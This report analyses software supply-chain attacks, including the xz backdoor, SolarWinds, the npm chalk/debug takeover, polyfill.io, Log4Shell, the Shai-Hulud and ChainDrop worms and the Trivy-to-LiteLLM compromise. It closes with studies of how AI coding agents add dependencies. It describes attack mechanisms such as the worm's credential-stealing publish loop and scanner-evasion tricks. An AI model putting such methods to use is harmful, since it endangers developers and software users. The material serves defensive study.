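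Kumar and Ens were probably invented for the purpose. Neither wrote to the list again, and the journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked databases. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, searched the project's records for accounts that behaved similarly and found several that had contributed briefly and then stopped, but could not connect them to the attacker.

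By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and published a first official release in March 2023. (Przymus and Durieux date that release to December 2022.) Over the next year Jia Tan took over more of the routine work. Two of these changes look suspicious in hindsight. Jia Tan arranged to receive the reports on xz from a Google service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them malformed input. Jia Tan also set up the project's account on GitHub when it moved there, and so gained control of it.

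Almost all of Jia Tan's other work was legitimate. Przymus and Durieux examined the project's 1,020 recorded changes and found that only eight were malicious. Documentation and translations made up the largest part of Jia Tan's contribution. They conclude that a patient attacker looks much like an enthusiastic volunteer, and that a maintainer who distrusts every volunteer will lose the honest ones. They suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation tools, and they expect language models to make such credibility easier to build.

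#### How the backdoor worked

The target was sshd, the program through which administrators log in to Linux servers remotely. Sshd comes from the OpenSSH project, which does not use xz. However, Debian, Fedora and some related systems had modified sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts a machine's services, when it was ready. The modified sshd loaded a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma, xz's compression library. The compression code therefore ran in the same process as the code that checks logins, with no isolation between them. The backdoor replaced one of the functions that verify login keys, which let anyone with the attacker's private key run any command on the server without logging in.

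The attacker delivered the backdoor in two parts. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added most of it to the public source, disguised as test files. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and nobody can review such files by reading them. The code that unpacked the hidden part and built it into the library was only in the release archive, the bundle that Linux distributions download to make their own packages. Release archives often contain generated files that are not in the public source, so an extra one attracted no attention. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, says the disguised files are harmless without the unpacking code.

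Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma at startup, which would apparently have disabled the attack. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, but distributions had not yet adopted it. Meanwhile, testers using Red Hat's systems began to see memory errors caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan published a misleading explanation and a fake fix, then released version 5.6.1 with a repaired backdoor on 9 March. Jia Tan also emailed a Fedora developer to get the new version included, and requests for the same thing appeared on Debian's bug tracker under further unknown names.

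#### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running tests on a Debian machine when he noticed that sshd was using too much processor time, even though nobody was authorised to log in. He told NPR, in *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* (2024), that he was annoyed at first because he was trying to do something else. He had also seen the memory errors. In his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found that the official release was the source.

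The malicious releases had been public for 34 days. They had reached Debian's testing versions, Fedora's development version and a beta of Fedora 40, but no major stable release, and nobody is known to have used the backdoor. Debian went back to an older version within hours of Freund's private report, then rebuilt the machines that build its packages. Collin reviewed almost three years of changes and published clean releases on 29 May.

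*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) calls the xz attack one of the most severe incidents in the history of Linux distributions because nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. That number measures how widely xz was used, but the backdoor attacked only sshd, and only on systems that had modified sshd in a particular way. Arch Linux and Gentoo had not modified it, so they were unaffected. The backdoor was dangerous because sshd controls remote access to servers. Cox estimates that two years of a competent engineer's time would cost less than a million dollars and the backdoor perhaps another million, while secret access to most of the world's Linux servers might be worth billions.

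Several common checks could not have caught the backdoor. The releases carried a valid signature, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign them. A hash would only have confirmed that everyone received the same malicious file. *Human-Certified Module Repositories* proposes review by several people and a trial run of each package in an isolated environment. More reviewers might well have questioned the test files. A trial run is less promising, because Freund found that the build added the hidden code to the library only when producing a Debian or Red Hat style package, and that the finished backdoor stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools. Building from the public source instead of the release archive would have left out the trigger. Arch Linux switched to this method on the day Freund reported the problem.

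Freund said that one unpaid person had maintained xz for nearly 20 years and that companies should pay for software they rely on, much as Tarr had argued in 2018. Funding might have given Collin paid help, which would have weakened the complaints about slow progress, but he could still have been deceived. Soon after the attack, two open-source foundations warned of a similar, unsuccessful attempt to take over a JavaScript project.

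### A compromised build system: SolarWinds

In the xz attack a maintainer betrayed the project, but at SolarWinds, an American software company, the developers did nothing malicious. The company sold Orion, a program that large organisations used to monitor their networks. Intruders had entered SolarWinds' network by September 2019, and in October they tested their method by slipping a harmless change into an Orion update. In February 2020 they installed a program on the company's build server that waited for Orion to be compiled, replaced one source file with a backdoored version, and restored the original when the compilation finished, so the developers' source code remained clean.

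SolarWinds then signed the result and, starting in March 2020, sent it to customers as an ordinary update. Customers who checked the signature confirmed, correctly, that the update came from SolarWinds. The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, which made it harder to connect odd behaviour with the update. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an affected version. The intruders went further into the networks of only a small share of them, and in February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

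In December 2020, about nine months after the first affected update, FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the backdoor while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. One early clue was that somebody had registered a second phone for confirming logins to an employee's account.

The method resembles the compiler trap door that Karger and Schell described in 1974, except that it doesn't copy itself. A cruder version appeared in 2015. Apple's programming tool, Xcode, was slow to download in China, so many developers got copies from local file-sharing sites. Attackers posted an altered copy that added malicious code to every iPhone app it built. Cox reports that this affected at least two widely used apps.

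The direct way to check whether someone has tampered with a build is to compile the same source on a second, independent system and compare the results. SolarWinds' customers could not do this because they did not have Orion's source. Users of open-source packages do have the source, but Solarin and colleagues found that a large share of packages do not rebuild to a matching file even when nobody has tampered with them.

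### A stolen account: chalk and debug

On 8 September 2025 Josh Junon, who maintained several of npm's most popular packages, received an email that appeared to come from npm. It warned that he would lose access to his account unless he renewed his two-factor authentication, the one-time code that npm asks for in addition to a password. A link in the email led to a fake npm website at npmjs.help. Junon entered his login details and a current code there, and the attacker used them to get into his real account.

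The attacker published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. They included chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which is installed automatically with Express. The added code ran in web browsers, where it looked for cryptocurrency payments and replaced the recipient's address with a similar-looking one that belonged to the attacker.

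Aikido, a security company that scans new npm releases automatically, reported the attack soon after publication. A developer also found it when a build failed because the malicious code called a function missing from the project's older version of Node.js. Junon publicly confirmed the takeover, and the main packages were clean again in about two hours. The known thefts totalled about a thousand dollars or less.

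Headlines about two billion weekly downloads exaggerated the exposure. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 24 million would have fallen within a two-hour window (two billion × 2/168). Many of those would have come from automated builds with a lockfile, which kept fetching the older versions. But the attacker reached a large part of the JavaScript world with one email, and a less conspicuous theft of passwords could have done much more damage. Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that spread from one npm account to another, appeared a week later.

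Two-factor authentication failed here because a person can be persuaded to type a code into the wrong site. A hardware security key would probably have prevented the login, since it works only with the genuine web address. Users could have avoided the attack by waiting even a day before installing new releases.

### A resource that changed owner: polyfill.io

A polyfill is a script that gives an old browser a feature it lacks. Polyfill.io was a free service that sent each visitor's browser only the polyfills it needed. Website owners could add it with one line in their pages. In February 2024 a company called Funnull acquired the domain and the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who had created the service but never owned the domain, advised everyone to remove it immediately and said modern websites no longer needed it. Two large hosting companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, offered safe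 copies.

Many site owners did not act. On 25 June the security company Sansec reported that the service was sending malicious code to visitors of more than 100,000 websites. The code redirected some mobile users to a betting site. It ran only on certain devices and at certain hours, and it avoided visitors who seemed to be site administrators, which made it harder to detect. Cloudflare began automatically replacing the links on sites it served, and the domain's registrar suspended the domain two days after Sansec's report. In 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull for supporting online investment scams and said that Funnull had bought the code and maliciously altered it.

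The new owner controlled the address legally, so it did not have to break in. Checking the script's hash would not have worked, because polyfill.io deliberately sent different scripts to different browsers. Site owners could have hosted their own copy or, as Betts recommended, stopped using the script. The sale and the warnings were public four months before Sansec's report, but to act on them, a site owner had to be paying attention to a line of code that someone may have added years earlier.

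### Log4Shell, an accidental flaw

The flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write logs, was accidental. Logs are running records that help programmers find faults. In 2013 Log4j's developers added a feature that let a log entry fetch information from elsewhere, but they did not foresee that outsiders often control what a program logs. If an attacker could get a certain form of text into the log, Log4j would download code from an address in the text and run it. On servers for the game Minecraft, an attacker could do this by sending a chat message.

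The flaw became public in December 2021 under the name Log4Shell, and a corrected version was available within days. Installing it took far longer, because many organisations did not know where they were using Log4j, and their developers had often never chosen it. Google's researchers found that in more than 80% of the affected packages on Maven Central the flaw was at least two steps down the dependency tree, and most often five. An intermediate package might have to publish its own update before the packages that relied on it could be fixed. Commercial products also contained Log4j, and their customers had to wait for the supplier to update them. Cox writes that most companies needed weeks or months to list their software and update it, and that the US Federal Trade Commission threatened legal action against those that failed to do so. One US government department reported spending 33,000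 hours on the problem.

Projects affected by Log4Shell in 2021 needed to update quickly, because attackers could exploit the old version until they did. But in the 2025 chalk and debug takeover, projects that kept their old versions for a day were safe. To install security fixes quickly and delay ordinary releases, a team must be able to tell them apart, and it needs an accurate list of its dependencies to know which fixes concern it.

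For each route, the table gives one check that had a realistic chance of stopping the attack, except for Log4Shell, where the check would only have shortened the repair.

| Route | What people trusted | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting (2016 experiment) | The name they had typed | Compare unfamiliar names with popular ones before installing |
| Dependency confusion (Birsan, PyTorch) | The installer's choice of registry | Tie internal names to the private registry |
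| Inherited maintainership (event-stream) | The new maintainer and a version range | Compare the published package with its public source |
| Inherited maintainership (xz) | The maintainer's signed release archive | Build from the public source |
| Compromised build system (SolarWinds) | The supplier's signature | Rebuild on an independent system and compare |
| Stolen account (chalk, debug) | The maintainer's login | Hardware security key; short wait before installing new releases |
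| Changed owner (polyfill.io) | A web address | Host a copy, or remove the script when ownership changes |
| Accidental flaw (Log4Shell) | A library's handling of outside text | Keep a full list of direct and transitive dependencies |

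## How do malicious packages spread from one project to the next?

A malicious package can spread by stealing publishing credentials from the people who install it. Many of them also publish packages of their own, and their computers often hold an access token, a string of characters that lets a program publish in its owner's name without a password. An attacker who steals the token can add malicious code to those packages too, and can continue the attack after the first package is fixed. The attacker who took over the chalk and debug packages in September 2025 targeted cryptocurrency payments instead, and that attack ended once clean releases replaced the bad ones.

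### The loop

Microsoft traced the steps in the code of ChainDrop, which attacked npm in August 2026:

1. A developer or an automated build machine installs a poisoned package, and an install script starts the malicious code.
2. The code searches the machine for tokens, passwords and keys, and sends them to the attacker.
3. If it finds an npm token, it looks up every package that the token's owner can publish.
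4. It downloads the latest release of each one, adds itself and an install script, raises the last part of the version number, and publishes the result.

The altered package still does its normal job, so its users have little reason to inspect it. The new release looks like a small update, so projects without a lockfile usually receive it the next time they install. Some of their developers publish packages too, and the malicious code, called a worm because it copies itself from victim to victim, then spreads to those packages.

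Automated build machines are especially useful targets because they often hold the credentials that a whole organisation uses to publish. To limit the damage from theft, some organisations give these machines credentials that expire soon after the job finishes. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that ChainDrop also searched the memory of running builds on GitHub for these short-lived credentials. Expiry offers little protection when the malicious code is already running inside the build.

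A simple model shows what makes a worm grow. Let n be the number of machines that run a poisoned package before somebody removes it, c the share of those machines that hold a publishing credential the worm can use, and k the number of further packages that each credential controls. One poisoned package then leads, on average, to this many more:

n × c × k

The worm spreads as long as the product is above 1. With invented values of 50 machines, 1% and 20 packages, each poisoned package leads to ten more. If defenders removed bad releases five times as fast, n would fall to about 10 and the product to 2, so the worm would still grow, but more slowly. Real outbreaks also slow down on their own, because more and more of the newly stolen credentials control packages that the worm has already altered.

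### Shai-Hulud and its variants

DEADC0DE's security blog post *Shai-Hulud* dates the worm's first outbreak to 15 September 2025 and calls it npm's first self-propagating supply-chain worm. One early victim was @ctrl/tinycolor, a package for handling colours. Security staff at first treated it as another hijacked package and replaced the stolen tokens, but then reports came in from many other places. Replacing a stolen token stops an attacker from using it again, but doesn't remove the copies that the worm has already published through other people's accounts.

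A second version followed in November 2025. A series of attacks known as Mini Shai-Hulud took place in April and May 2026. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) attributes them to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The attacks began in packages for SAP's business software and had reached more than 170 npm packages and a handful on PyPI by mid-May. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that one compromised account published 639 malicious versions of packages in the @antv family within one hour in May.

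Also in May, people claiming to belong to TeamPCP released the worm's source code and invited others to modify it, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Attackers no longer need to write a worm themselves and only have to steal a first account. The release also made it harder to tell from the code who is behind an attack.

Many malicious releases can appear at once without a worm. On 17 June 2026 an attacker republished 141 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, in 45 minutes. Makari found in *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* that each package had gained the same new dependency, a malicious imitation of a date library. A separate account had published the imitation the day before. Because all 141 packages belonged to one project, the attacker could alter them without spreading from one publisher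 to another, which corresponds to a very large k in the model.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

In March 2026, malicious code spread between projects through Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that thousands of projects run automatically whenever they build their software. A scanner has to read most of the build environment, so it often has access to passwords and tokens.

Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes how the attack developed. In late February, somebody exploited a badly configured automated job in Trivy's GitHub project and stole an access token. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at once, and later acknowledged that the attackers might have seen some of the new ones.

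On 19 March TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to alter 76 of the 77 release tags of the tool that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a label for one version of a project's code, but the project's owner can move it to different code. Projects that asked for an old version by its tag therefore received new, malicious code, even though their developers may have believed they had pinned that version. The code stole credentials from the build machine before the real scan ran and produced its normal output.

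Over the next few days, the group used what it had stolen to attack npm, Docker Hub (a registry for ready-made software environments) and another security scanner, Checkmarx's KICS. The npm attack was a worm that infected 28 packages from one publisher in under a minute.

The attackers next compromised LiteLLM, a Python package with about 3.4 million downloads a day that gives programs a common way to call AI models from many companies. The project ran Trivy in its automated builds, and Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, thought that this had probably exposed its PyPI credentials. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious releases straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and ran its hidden code when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file called litellm_init.pth. Python reads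 .pth files every time it starts, so the malware ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. As with PyTorch's torchtriton in 2022, a ban on install scripts would not have stopped it.

#### The crash that revealed the attack

Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, installed LiteLLM unintentionally. According to a timeline from FutureSearch (2026), McMahon's code editor started an old plug-in at 10:58, six minutes after the second release appeared. The plug-in depended on LiteLLM but did not pin a version, so the editor's tools fetched the newest one.

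The malware started a second Python process to do its work. Because of a mistake in the malware, each new process read the same .pth file at startup and launched another, which programmers call a fork bomb. About 11,000 processes froze the laptop. McMahon forced it to restart at 11:09, which interrupted the malware while it was installing a backdoor. McMahon then investigated the freeze with the help of an AI coding agent, found the malware and published a warning.

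Trend Micro suggests that without this mistake the malware might have run unnoticed for days or weeks, but that may be too pessimistic. Datadog Security Labs reported that the same campaign reached Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, on 27 March. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 45 minutes after the upload and blocked the release 1 hour 57 minutes later, for a total exposure of 3 hours 42 minutes (PyPI, 2026). The comparison is not quite fair, because people were already looking for the group's work by then.

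#### How long LiteLLM was exposed

Sources disagree on how long the LiteLLM releases were available. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46 minutes and counts about 47,000 downloads in that time. Trend Micro says about three hours, and Willison wrote on the day that it was a few hours. If the 46 minutes began with the first release, they ended at 11:25, only 16 minutes after McMahon restarted the laptop. That leaves very little time to work out what had happened and report it, so the longer estimate seems more plausible unless somebody else had already warned PyPI. If the longer estimate is right, the total number of downloads was higher than 47,000.

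Pinning LiteLLM to a fixed version would have kept most projects safe. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned and took the newest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions. This does not mean that 88% of their users received one, because many already had LiteLLM installed or used their own lockfile.

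When Trend Micro wrote its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used the credentials stolen through LiteLLM. *Batten Down Your Packages*, a later review by Google's threat researchers (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), reported that the group made money from its February to May campaign by selling stolen data or working with extortion gangs.

### ChainDrop

On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data, and several related packages. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reconstructs the day from public records. At 09:02 UTC the attacker added malicious files to keyv's source. At 09:35 the project's own release system built and published them as keyv 6.0.0, so the release carried valid provenance, a signed record of the source and build process that produced it.

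The worm appeared in a package from an unrelated publisher about three minutes later. The first public alarm came at 10:17 and npm began removing releases at 10:39, but the worm kept spreading for more than two and a half hours after that. By 13:20 it had spread from 11 of Wray's packages to 433 others. At 18:10 two of the packages still had a malicious version as the default.

In keyv, the attacker left the library's working code unchanged and added only two extra files, an install script and the entries for them in the manifest. The script downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to start the hidden code. The worm could also plant files that would restart it from a code editor or an AI coding tool. It got the address for the stolen data from the Ethereum blockchain rather than storing a fixed one. Unit 42 saw the attacker change the address that same day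 without altering any infected package.

The 433 packages came from far fewer publishers. Likhith counted more than a dozen affected organisations, and four groups of packages, each with its own prefix, made up 335 of the 433. The total therefore depended largely on how many packages each account controlled, and is a poor guide to how many machines the worm infected.

#### Packages or versions?

Some reports said ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages and others said more than 1,300, but the larger number counts package versions. TechRadar's headline refers to 1,300 packages, but its article quotes the security company Aikido as finding 1,381 versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly refers to over 1,300 package versions. Trent still referred to 1,300 packages in October.

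Corgea (2026), a security company, collected counts from several trackers. The table adds Likhith's, which comes from StepSecurity.

| Tracker | Packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs | 384 | 1,136 |
| Aikido | 444 | 1,381 |
| StepSecurity | 444 | 2,212 |
| SafeDep | 444 | 2,234 |

The trackers counted at different times, while the worm was still publishing versions and npm was still deleting them. The worm also published many versions of some packages, about five per package by StepSecurity's figures, so the trackers' version counts differed far more than their package counts. Aikido's package count is the least certain, because TechRadar quotes it as 868 and Corgea as 444. The lower figure agrees with two other trackers.

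#### Two billion installs a month

Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that the affected packages had about two billion installs a month between them. Nearly all of these installs came from six of Wray's packages. Monthly download figures from Elastic, a company that makes search and security software, add up to about 1.36 billion for five of them, and Muncaster's figure of 557 million for the sixth, file-entry-cache, brings the total to about 1.9 billion. The hundreds of packages that the worm reached by itself account for very few of the installs.

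As with chalk and debug, the two billion figure reflects the packages' normal popularity, and far fewer people could have received the worm in the hours the bad releases were available. Keyv 6.0.0 also started a new major version, so a project that specified ^5.6.0 would not have installed it. The malicious releases of flat-cache and file-entry-cache were more dangerous because they looked like small updates to existing versions. But ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript, uses both, so one installation of ESLint can add to the download count of each.

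Direct evidence of infection is much scarcer. Unit 42 detected the worm running in ten separate environments and found 453 public GitHub repositories, across five accounts, that matched the way the worm stored stolen data. Both figures are minimums, since Unit 42 cannot see every company's machines or search private repositories.

### From September to December 2026

Later attacks were smaller. In early September, Aikido found four new npm packages carrying the same malicious code as the @antv attack in May. By then npm was holding every new release for 5 to 15 minutes while an automatic scanner checked it. Woollacott reports that the code passed the check even though its hash had been public for months, which suggests a faulty checking process more than well-hidden code.

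On 8 October an attacker used the release system of Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolation, to publish a version of its npm package containing malware related to ChainDrop. Trent reports that researchers noticed it within minutes and that npm removed it. The package had about 12,000 downloads a week, far fewer than keyv, but its users may well have had valuable credentials on their machines.

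The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) described the most recent case, which is not a worm, on 3 December. The campaign had been running since 25 September. The attacker split the malicious code between two packages from different accounts so that neither looked dangerous alone. The code also stayed encrypted unless the program had already loaded requests, the popular Python library for fetching web pages. A scanner that tested the package without requests would find nothing wrong, but a developer working on a real web application would probably have it loaded. In 2018, the event-stream attacker similarly encrypted code so that only Copay's description could unlock it.

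### How common are malicious packages?

Published counts of malicious packages are large and rising quickly. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that keeps a public list of them, recorded more than fifteen times as many in 2025 as in 2024 (an increase of 1,444%), according to Vanderlee and Carrera. Sonatype, which sells dependency management tools, counted over 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025, equal to almost a tenth of the number of packages npm held in October 2024.

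Any developer's chance of installing a malicious package is far below one in ten. Totals of this size depend heavily on the definition of "malicious", since a broad one can include spam and trivial uploads along with programs that steal passwords. In November 2025 Infosecurity Magazine reported that an npm worm called IndonesianFoods had published 44,000 packages. These mostly flooded the registry with junk and did not steal credentials. If Sonatype included all of them, that one campaign accounts for about a tenth of its total. Such campaigns and better detection may also explain part of the OpenSSF increase.

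The counts also miss packages that nobody has caught yet. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023 as part of one campaign, which was still in the news in October 2026.

Counting packages also gives a misspelled name that nobody ever typed the same weight as a compromised release of LiteLLM. Those eight npm packages received about 40,000 downloads in just over three years, or roughly 1,000 a month, while the two LiteLLM releases received roughly 1,000 a minute. A table of malicious packages would count the npm campaign as eight and the LiteLLM campaign as one, or as two if it counted versions.

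Even download counts overstate the harm. Security scanners and mirrors (servers that keep copies of a registry) download packages without running them, and one automated build can fetch the same package many times a day. Some machines that do run the malicious code hold nothing worth stealing. But one install on a machine with the right publishing token can be enough to spread the code to more packages.

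## Do coding agents add more dependencies than people do?

Every new dependency gives attackers another way into a project. In established open-source projects, coding agents seem to add fewer dependencies per pull request than people do, although the versions they choose are somewhat more likely to have known flaws. The evidence on new projects is weaker because the studies measure what agents install but not what people would install for the same job.

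Most of the evidence on established projects comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public collection of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub up to 1 August 2025. It contains 932,791 pull requests from OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects that have more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. The agents in the collection are now well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

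### Two counts of the same collection

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined 26,760 pull requests from this subset, written in TypeScript or JavaScript, Python, Go and C#. Twist and Zhang searched the lines agents added to code files for import statements, which load a library, and the lines added to manifests for new dependencies. Agents imported an external library in 21.8% of the pull requests but added a dependency in only 1.3%, so they mostly seemed to use packages the project already had. The 345 pull requests that added dependencies added 2,128 in total, an average of 0.08 per pull request across the whole sample.

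Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, searched all 33,596 pull requests in the subset, across seven package ecosystems. They reconstructed each changed manifest before and after the pull request and compared the two. Agents made 53,277 dependency changes, of which 45.0% were additions, 25.5% version updates and 29.5% removals. That is about 24,000 additions, or 0.71 per pull request, nine times Twist and Zhang's rate.

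Differences in the languages covered explain only part of this gap. Singla and colleagues report that 71.8% of the dependency changes were in npm, which Twist and Zhang also covered. If that share applies to the agents' additions, Singla and colleagues found about 17,000 new npm dependencies, while Twist and Zhang found 95. Outside npm, the counts are much closer, at roughly 6,800 and 2,000, and Singla and colleagues' count includes registries such as Maven Central that Twist and Zhang left out.

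The most likely cause is how Twist and Zhang read package.json, npm's manifest. A line such as `"lodash": "~4.17.21"` looks like many other settings in that file, and only the heading above it shows that it names a dependency. When an agent adds one line to an existing list, the added lines don't include the heading. A program that reads only added lines may therefore miss the dependency unless the agent created the whole file.

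This is an inference from the published method, but the results fit it. Although 2,847 TypeScript pull requests imported external libraries, only nine appeared to add dependencies, with an average of more than ten each. Go's manifest also usually groups dependencies under a heading, and only 16 Go pull requests appeared to add dependencies, with an average of almost 13 each. In Python's requirements.txt and C#'s project files, a dependency line can be recognised on its own, and the counts were higher, at 200 and 120 pull requests, with averages of about six and five dependencies. Twist and Zhang checked 100 sets of changes per language by hand, but if few of those touched a manifest, the check could easily have missed the problem.

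Singla and colleagues' figure may be too high. A large project can have dozens of manifests, one for each part, and a package added to all of them may count dozens of times. AIDev also stores agents' work commit by commit (a commit is a saved set of changes), so a package that an agent adds, removes and adds again could count twice. Twist and Zhang's method can overcount too, because a version update also appears as an added line. Even so, 0.08 is almost certainly too low for projects that use npm.

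Twist and Zhang also found that agents gave a version for 75.0% of the new dependencies. This is only partly reassuring, because the manifests for JavaScript and Go more or less require a version, and an open-ended requirement such as ">=1.0" counts as one without pinning anything. The share was 82.5% for Python and 46.9% for C#.

They also found that the additions leaned towards testing and development tools, which they considered cautious. But 58% of all the additions were in Python, where the most common were mainly ordinary libraries such as requests, openai and numpy. Development tools are not especially safe either, because they often run on machines that hold publishing credentials, as the attack through Trivy showed.

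### Agents compared with people

Singla and colleagues also analysed 6,618 of the pull requests in AIDev that people opened, using the same method. They counted a version as known-vulnerable only if its flaw was already public at the time of the pull request. The rates per pull request in this table are calculated from their totals.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
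| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Packages added or updated, per pull request | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 | 659 |
| Known-vulnerable choices per 100 packages added or updated | 2.46 | 1.64 |
| Known-vulnerable choices per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Known-vulnerable versions removed or replaced | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net change in known-vulnerable dependencies | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

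Updates made up 15.8% of the people's changes. That leaves about 30,000 additions, or 4.5 per pull request, compared with 0.7 for the agents. The agents made worse choices per package but fewer bad choices per pull request, because they touched far fewer packages. The rate per package is a better measure of how well an agent chooses. The rate per pull request would measure the effect of replacing a person with an agent only if both did the same work.

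The gap between agents' and people's rates per package is also less certain than it looks from the large totals. If agents had chosen known-vulnerable versions at the same rate as people, they would have chosen about 617, which is about 307 fewer than they did. A few big pull requests that copied an outdated template into many folders could account for much of that difference. Singla and colleagues treated the human figures as context and did not test the gap in rates statistically.

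Critical flaws made up 12.0% of the flaws the agents introduced and 23.3% of those the people introduced. Per package added or updated, the two groups introduced critical flaws at almost the same rate, but the agents introduced more flaws overall, and the extra ones were mainly of moderate or high severity.

The vulnerable versions that agents chose were harder to fix than those people chose. Moving to a safe version meant a major version upgrade, which may break existing code, in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the people's. That would fit a model choosing old releases that appear in its training data, an explanation that controlled tests of version choice can examine more directly. A corrected version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, so Singla and colleagues recommend checking versions against public advisories before accepting a pull request.

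#### Why the net effect is hard to interpret

Overall, agents' changes added a net 98 vulnerable dependencies, while people's changes removed a net 1,316. The difference comes mostly from repairs. When people removed or updated a package, the old version had a known flaw 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% for agents. This may reflect their tasks more than their judgement. A maintainer working through security alerts will remove many known flaws, while an agent asked to add a button will probably remove none. Deleting an abandoned folder can also count as fixing every vulnerable dependency in its manifest.

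Studies differ on how much dependency maintenance agents do. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), new features account for 43% of the agents' pull requests and bug fixes for 24%. Only 4.5% are labeled "build" or "chore", the labels developers normally use for routine dependency updates. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) lists dependency management among the tasks that agents support most often. Both could be right, since a pull request for a new feature can also change dependencies.

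The projects differ as well. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which describes an earlier version of AIDev, took its human pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars, whereas the agents' pull requests in the current subset come from projects with more than 100 stars. The human sample excludes only pull requests that agents created, so some of the people probably used coding assistants.

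*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests take to resolve. Among projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, these differences were larger for the agents' pull requests. The finding is about speed, but projects probably also differ in their customs about dependencies.

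A few projects also dominate the collection. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew its sample from a pool of 19,403 AIDev pull requests, the same number as the merged pull requests in Twist and Zhang's study. One project, mochilang/mochi, supplied 39.3% of the pool, and the two largest together supplied 57.5%, or about 11,000 pull requests. If none of those 11,000 changed a dependency, leaving them out would raise the agents' average in Singla and colleagues' study from 1.1 packages added or updated per pull request to 1.7, still far below the average of 6.1 for people.

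The agents also differ from one another. The next table combines each agent's share of the dependency changes, from Singla and colleagues, with the number of pull requests from *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026).

| Author | Pull requests | Share of agents' dependency changes | Dependency changes per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 23.6% | 0.6 |
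| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 33.5% | 3.6 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 29.6% | 3.3 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 10.6% | 3.7 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 2.7% | 3.1 |
| People | 6,618 | – | 9.6 |

Codex opened almost two-thirds of the agents' pull requests and rarely changed dependencies in them, perhaps because of the kinds of project it worked on. The other four agents averaged about 3.5 dependency changes per pull request. People averaged more than those four, but less than three times as many. When Codex is included, people averaged about six times as many as the agents.

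A few very large pull requests can also skew the averages. Twist and Zhang attribute much of the variety in newly added packages to a small number of pull requests that created entire projects. In Singla and colleagues' comparison, the median number of added lines was similar for people and agents (62 in one group and 72 in the other), but the largest quarter of pull requests each added at least 534 lines for people and 254 for agents. The typical pull request from a person may therefore add no more packages than an agent's, with a minority of huge ones producing most of the difference.

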